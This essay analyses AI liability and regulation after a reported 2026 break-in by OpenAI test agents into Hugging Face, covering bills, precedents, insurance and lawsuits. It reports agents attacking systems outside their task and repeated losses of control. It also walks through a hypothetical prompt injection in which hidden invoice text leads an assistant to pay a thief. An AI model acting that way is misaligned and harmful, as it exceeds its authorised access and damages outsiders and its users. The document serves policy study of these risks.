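On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face break-in, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting two other senior officials (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Companies would also have to report serious failures. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Reason, *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

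A kill switch probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in. OpenAI could already stop its agents, but chose to restart its tests after the warning of 5 July. The duty to report failures might have helped more, if it had covered that warning. A kill switch also wouldn't stop a worm that runs an open model on hijacked computers. It would be most useful if a company knew its system was causing harm and hesitated to turn it off.

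Three broader proposals followed, none of which has become law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is separate from the SAFE reporting scheme that Nvidia, Cisco and others proposed.

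| Proposal | What sets it apart | Nearest software precedent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown ability and federal orders to use it | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations check developers, with no binding federal safety standards | Payment-card assessors |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing a model | FedRAMP certification |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Cyber Resilience Act, for the standards only |

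The AI bills resemble these precedents only loosely. Card companies can assess a shop against a specific rule about injection attacks, while the organisations checking AI developers under the FRONTIER Act would have no binding federal standard to apply. The Act's original July version would have had a new Commerce Department official license those organisations. Unlike FedRAMP, which controls only what the government buys, the MONITOR Act would control what anyone can release.

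The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the European approach of minimum standards before sale, but some of its provisions have no counterpart in software security. It would let the regulator require companies to set limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work. No government has ever told a software company to improve its product more slowly for safety. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for some harm to outsiders.

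The White House has mostly preferred voluntary measures. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July it set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI discovers. Gold Eagle is closer to the first CERT, which had a coordinating role, than to any product rule. In September the heads of the main AI companies and President Trump signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external audits. A White House body called the SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

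The FTC has used powers it already had. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, reportedly asking for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. This follows the line of cases that began with Guess, but those concerned companies that failed to protect their own customers' data. In July 2026 the victim was another company, so a case about the break-in itself would have to extend the precedent. A case about what OpenAI or Anthropic had told customers about safety would fit it much better.

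Several states have gone ahead without Congress. California has required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*.

### Before or after a disaster?

Some people want binding rules now because they think companies can't restrain themselves. Senator Adam Schiff, the MONITOR Act's sponsor, said in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that voluntary promises are hard to keep because a company that slows down for safety may lose to one that doesn't. He also points to social media, which Congress left to regulate itself. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set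 their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful.

The history of software rules gives this side another argument, because rules take so long to arrive.

| Starting point | Rule | Time until it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai's attack on Dyn, October 2016 | California's device law | 3 years 2 months |
| Mirai's attack on Dyn, October 2016 | Britain's device law | 7 years 6 months |
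| Mirai's attack on Dyn, October 2016 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | 11 years 2 months |
| Discovery of the SolarWinds attack, December 2020 | First attestation deadline | 3 years 6 months |

Even at California's pace, a rule prompted by the Hugging Face break-in would not apply until September 2029. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. But that wait is ordinary for a product rule. Manufacturers had about 15 months to prepare for California's device law and have three years for the main part of the Cyber Resilience Act.

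Opponents reply that early rules can entrench bad practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Reason that companies may aim for the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer, which would create a "false baseline of safety". Heartland's certificate illustrates that danger. Thierer also said that OpenAI's system had been directed to do something and then did it, but this point is weaker because METR found that agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway.

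In their response to NIST, Greenstadt and colleagues warn that heavy rules could stifle academic research. They describe a university system that was considering "AI Risk Officers" who would have to approve AI research in advance, and they doubt that enough people have the expertise for the job. The same shortage could affect the embedded evaluators in the SAFE AI Act and the auditors that companies must hire by the end of December.

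Each side has a point about a different kind of rule. The ban on default passwords wrote a mature practice into law, with no apparent harm. The Wassenaar controls tried to define a whole category of dangerous technology early and restricted the wrong people. If maturity is the test, Congress could already require tamper-proof records, spending limits enforced outside the model, a working shutdown procedure and prompt reports of break-ins. It has much less basis for writing a maximum attack success rate into law. AgentDojo's original attacks were a serious test at first but became almost useless in about two years, and almost any leading model would now pass a legal test based on them.

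Congress can leave details like these to a regulator, as the SAFE AI Act would, but the regulator must be able to revise them quickly. The card companies have updated their standard many times because they didn't need legislative approval. Critics could also say that the card companies wrote rules for others to pay for. A standard written by AI companies could instead require too little of those companies.

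Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings in bipartisan support for some proposals, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law hard to predict. Until Congress passes one, the strongest pressure on AI companies in the United States may come from state laws, the FTC and the government's terms for buying software.

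## Who pays when insecure software or AI does harm?

Product rules and purchasing terms can prevent harm, but they rarely compensate victims. When malware wrecks a company's computers, the company usually bears most of the loss, because it can't recover money from the attacker and the software's licence rules out most claims against the maker. AI agents can also cause harm without anyone intending an attack, which makes it harder to decide who should pay.

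### Intent and the Morris worm

A jury convicted Robert Morris under a 1986 computer crime law. The law covered anyone who intentionally gained access to certain computers without authorisation and caused losses of at least $1,000 by damaging information or keeping legitimate users out. Morris appealed, arguing that the government also had to prove he meant to cause the harm. He had designed the worm to use little computing time and usually not to reinfect a machine.

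The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The 1984 version of the law put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress put "intentionally" before the access only. The judges concluded that Congress wanted to protect people who stumble into someone else's files, not people who break in on purpose and do more damage than they planned. Some remarks in the congressional record supported Morris, but the judges gave more weight to the change in wording.

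Morris also argued that he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, so he had at most exceeded his authorised access. The court replied that he had used holes in the mail program and the user directory to get into other computers, rather than using them to send mail or look people up. His worm also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

Morris avoided prison. The trial judge fined him $10,050, gave him three years of probation at his own expense and ordered him to do 400 hours of community service. The fine was about 6 per cent of the losses that just two government laboratories reported from the worm, and fines go to the government rather than to victims.

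### When nobody meant to break in

The Morris ruling applies easily to someone who tells an AI agent to get into any computer it can. Morris didn't choose each machine his worm entered either, and the court still held that he intended the access.

It applies badly to the Hugging Face break-in. Under present law only a person or a company can commit a felony, although *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* reports that Nate Soares, who heads an AI risk organisation, called the attack "GPT's first felony". OpenAI's staff told the agents to attack test programs, not Hugging Face. The Second Circuit quoted a Senate report saying that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Restarting the tests after the warning of 5 July may have been careless, but that isn't the same as intending a break-in. A prosecutor would have a better case against a company that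 kept running agents after learning that they were breaking into strangers' computers.

Some scholars would make companies liable for their AI agents as employers are liable for their employees. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that employers are liable in this way only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so it can't commit one. The article argues that courts and legislatures should deal with AI systems in their own right rather than pretend that their actions are human ones.

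A victim can avoid the question of intent by suing for negligence, which requires only that the company failed to take reasonable care. Herbosch (2025) warns in *Liability for AI Agents* that negligence claims are also harder with AI, because a system can act in ways its developer didn't program or fully foresee. That shouldn't defeat a claim, since courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. After July 2026, an AI developer can't easily claim that a break-in by its agents was unforeseeable.

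### Why software makers seldom pay

In 1988 a newspaper reader noticed the irony of vendors blaming Morris for security holes in software they had shipped. Those vendors faced little risk in court, and most software makers still do, for three reasons.

A software licence usually disclaims any promise that the program works and limits damages to roughly what the customer paid. In the 1990s the building contractor M. A. Mortenson prepared a bid with Timberline's software, and a bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Timberline knew about the bug and had already fixed it for some customers. In 2000 the supreme court of Washington State held that the licence limited Mortenson's claim to the price of the software.

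The economic loss rule limits claims by people who never signed a licence. Someone who has lost only money, with no injury or damage to property, generally can't sue for negligence. A shop owner can sue the maker of a faulty heater that burns down the shop, but usually has only whatever rights the contract gives if faulty software lets thieves empty the shop's bank account. The rule stops one mistake from producing endless claims, but it also blocks many claims over insecure software, because most of the harm is financial. In 2009 the highest court in Massachusetts used it to reject negligence claims over fraudulent purchases made with card numbers stolen from the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club.

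The last difficulty is showing what reasonable care would have been. All large programs have bugs, so a bug alone doesn't prove negligence. In addition, a criminal usually did the immediate damage. But courts can require more care than is customary in an industry. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

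### A minimum standard and a safe harbour

The main argument for changing these rules is that makers can best prevent flaws but bear little of the cost when they don't. Schneier, in *On Software Liabilities*, repeats a complaint from 2003 that the owner of the attacked network pays everything. He wants courts to divide the loss among the maker, the attacker, whoever wrote the attack tool and the network's owner, as they do after a car crash with several causes. He adds that restaurants can't rule out every kind of food poisoning, but we still hold them responsible for some of it.

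Jim Dempsey, whose proposal Schneier was discussing, sorts flaws into three groups. Makers would be liable for flaws they should easily have found, starting with well-known types on MITRE's list, but not for flaws nobody could reasonably expect them to find. For everything in between, makers that had followed good development practice would have a safe harbour, which would protect them from some or all of the liability. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy also called for software liability with a safe harbour, but Congress never passed such a law.

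Robert Thau, a commenter on Schneier's post, objected that understanding a type of flaw doesn't mean anyone can find every instance of it. Some injection flaws appear only under very particular conditions. Another reader thought a safe harbour would let makers follow every procedure and still ship a bad product.

Thau's objection is a strong argument against treating every flaw on MITRE's list alike. It is weaker for SQL injection, because a company can replace every unsafe query without working out which ones an attacker could exploit. Memory errors in old C++ code are much harder to rule out. A sensible minimum would therefore include only flaws with an easy, general fix.

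Dempsey's groups have a further weakness when applied to AI, because they depend on how hard a flaw is to find. Prompt injection is easy to find, but nobody knows how to remove it. Treating it as an obvious flaw would make every maker of an email agent liable for selling one, while excusing it as unavoidable would protect even a maker who connected an agent to a bank account without any limits. The legal minimum would have to apply to the controls around the model, such as a program that checks payments.

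### The EU's new product rules

The European Union has removed two of the three obstacles for consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless, and the maker can't use a licence to exclude the claim.

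Several provisions concern security. A court can consider a product's cybersecurity when deciding whether it was defective. The maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update, and a criminal's exploiting a defect doesn't reduce the maker's liability. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. A maker can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product, but that would be hard to show for prompt injection, which has been publicly known since 2022.

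The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that a person doesn't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and companies can't claim under it. A person may therefore have a claim if an AI assistant deletes their family photographs, but would have to rely on other law if it sent their savings to a thief.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault. The European Commission withdrew it, and the European Parliament declined to challenge that decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

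### Cyber insurance as a test

Supporters of liability often expect it to improve security through insurers. An insurer would inspect each customer, charge careless ones more and require precautions, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that this approach has already been tried in cybersecurity, with disappointing results.

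In 2002 California passed a law that made companies report stolen personal data. Victims learned of the thefts and sued, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. A 2015 study put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million, more than six times the $170,000 spent on notifying people. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the insurance market grow. Officials believed insurers had better data than the government and could update their requirements every year.

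The market grew, but insurers never learned to measure the risk well. Companies hid many incidents, so insurers had little data, and attackers changed their methods each time defences improved. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid investigating a breach closely because people suing the insured company could obtain the findings. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry.

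Inspecting customers was also expensive, so most insurers sent questionnaires instead. These asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. A company could honestly say yes even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers mostly set prices by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect little or no discount.

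Tech Policy Press is more positive, crediting nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. The two accounts are compatible because an insurer can spread a precaution by requiring it of every customer, even if it can't tell which customers are safest. For AI agents, an insurer could require a payment limit enforced outside the model.

### The NotPetya disputes

NotPetya also revealed that insurers and customers disagreed about what their policies covered. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay because Western governments had blamed Russia's military for the attack, and the policies excluded hostile or warlike action by a government. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, holding that the exclusion required some kind of military action, which didn't include a cyberattack on a company that supplied accounting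 software to civilian customers. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022 over a claim of more than $100 million.

Insurers responded by changing the wording of their policies. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks, including any that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Customers now know more about what they are buying, but they have less cover against the worst attacks.

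Insurers fear such attacks because one flaw, in Windows for example, can hit thousands of customers at once across industries and regions, whereas a hurricane damages only one region. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same difficulty with AI because so many companies rely on a few models. A prompt worm that spread among agents using one popular model would be an example.

Some insurers are already withdrawing from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* relays a 2025 assessment that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk, and strains five more. The most basic failure is that insurers can't see which models their customers run or check that the controls customers describe are in place. Start-ups are trying to fill the gap, according to a LawAI reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, written by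 someone who works for one of those start-ups.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues for requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, while an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money. But cyber insurers also risked their own money, and they still set prices by customers' revenue. Compulsory insurance might work better if the law also gave insurers access to incident records and systems. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer to start with regulation, including compulsory reports and audits. They note that Congress didn't pass a general law on reporting cyber incidents in critical industries until 2022, ten years after the meeting about insurance.

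### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by allowing its agents to enter other people's systems. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim depends on proving that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

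The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents involved outsiders, but the total is not a count of confirmed attacks. The state says OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns.

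OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta have admitted to similar incidents, but it is weaker as a legal defence. The tug owner could have made the same complaint about radios, and OpenAI could have expected a problem that every developer has found.

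Public nuisance is a flexible claim, and courts disagree about what it covers. California's courts have been fairly receptive. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law unsuitable for claims about products. OpenAI could argue that lead paint stays on the wall, whereas the company has shut down the research model and the package service. The state would have to show that the danger continues.

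The money wouldn't go to Hugging Face. California wants an order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, so the total would depend mainly on what the court counts as a violation:

```
80 incidents:              80 × $2,500 × 2        = $400,000
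1 million misled people:   1,000,000 × $2,500 × 2 = $5 billion
```

The second count is hypothetical, but California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading claim. A judge can also award less. If the court counted incidents, the penalty would be $400,000, which OpenAI could easily afford, so the order to change its practices would matter much more than the penalty.

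Florida took a different approach in June, in a suit about harm from ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit seeks damages and includes claims for negligence and strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness. The negligence claim directly raises the question of reasonable care, while California can win its case without a general ruling on how carefully a company must build an AI system.

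### What Congress might change

The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This would cover Hugging Face's situation, which the Morris ruling doesn't, because Hugging Face wouldn't need to prove that OpenAI's staff meant to break in. Hugging Face also had no contract with OpenAI that could limit its claim. It is less clear how the clause would apply after a prompt injection, because a court would have to decide whether an action was "unintended" when an outsider intended it.

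Other proposals adapt product law. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would let people sue a developer for a defective design if a reasonable alternative was feasible, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. For an agent that makes payments, a spending limit outside the model is feasible, but a model that never obeys an injected instruction isn't. The bill would also make licence terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability. Deployers, the businesses that use a developer's system, could be liable if they substantially altered it or deliberately misused it.

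A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 explicitly covers financial losses and uses joint and several liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Under this rule, a victim can collect all the damages from any one of the responsible companies, which then has to recover the other companies' shares from them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, proposes something similar in a model bill that would also cancel contracts in which a leading developer shifts its liability onto smaller businesses.

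### One fraudulent invoice

Suppose a small architecture firm uses an AI assistant to handle its bills. A software company, the deployer, built the assistant on a model that it rents from a large developer. A thief emails the firm a fake supplier invoice with new bank details, and hides text in it telling the assistant that someone has already verified them. An employee asks the assistant to pay the outstanding invoices, and it sends $40,000 to the thief. The bank probably owes nothing, because the assistant used the firm's own credentials to order the payment.

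The thief owes the full amount under every approach but has usually disappeared, so the table assumes that the thief pays only in the first row. It also assumes that the licence limits claims to a year's fees, or $600, and that a court would assign 20 per cent of the blame to the model's maker, 60 per cent to the deployer and 20 per cent to the firm.

| Approach | Thief | Model maker | Deployer | Architecture firm |
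|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal case, thief caught with the money | $40,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual US licence terms | 0 | 0 | $600 | $39,400 |
| Minimum standard, no check on new payees | 0 | 0 | $40,000 | 0 |
| Safe harbour, an employee approved the new payee | 0 | 0 | 0 | $40,000 |
| Shared liability, as in Blackburn's draft | 0 | $8,000 | $24,000 | $8,000 |
| EU Product Liability Directive alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | $40,000 |
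| SAFE AI Act clause, if the firm isn't a third party | 0 | 0 | 0 | $40,000 |
| SAFE AI Act clause, if the firm is a third party | 0 | $40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalties, as in California's suit | 0 | 0 | 0 | $40,000 |

In the last row, the deployer might also owe the state a penalty if it had advertised the assistant as safe, but the firm would still bear its loss.

Insurance could change who bears the loss without changing who is responsible. If the firm's policy covered this kind of fraud up to $25,000, the firm would lose $15,000. The insurer could try to recover its payment from the deployer, but it would have only the firm's rights, so the same $600 limit would apply. Many such policies also require someone to call the supplier before paying a new account. If the assistant skipped that call, the insurer might refuse the claim.

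The deployer should probably bear most of this loss if it sold the assistant without a check on new payees. In a 1947 case about another barge, Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable when it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. If a check on new payees costs $10 a year for each customer, and would prevent a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $40,000, then:

```
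cost of the check         = $10
expected loss prevented   = 0.001 × $40,000 = $40
```

These figures are invented, but the check would be worth adding at any cost below $40. The firm couldn't have added it to someone else's product, and the model's maker may not have known that this customer would let the model send money.

The case against the model's maker is stronger if it advertised the model as safe for payments, or knew of an unusual weakness and didn't disclose it. With agents such as Muse and OpenAI's dots, the same company makes the model and sells the product, so it couldn't blame a separate deployer. The user should bear more of the loss if the agent displayed the new account details and the user approved them. But users tire of approval requests, so a court should ask whether the request made the change of account obvious.
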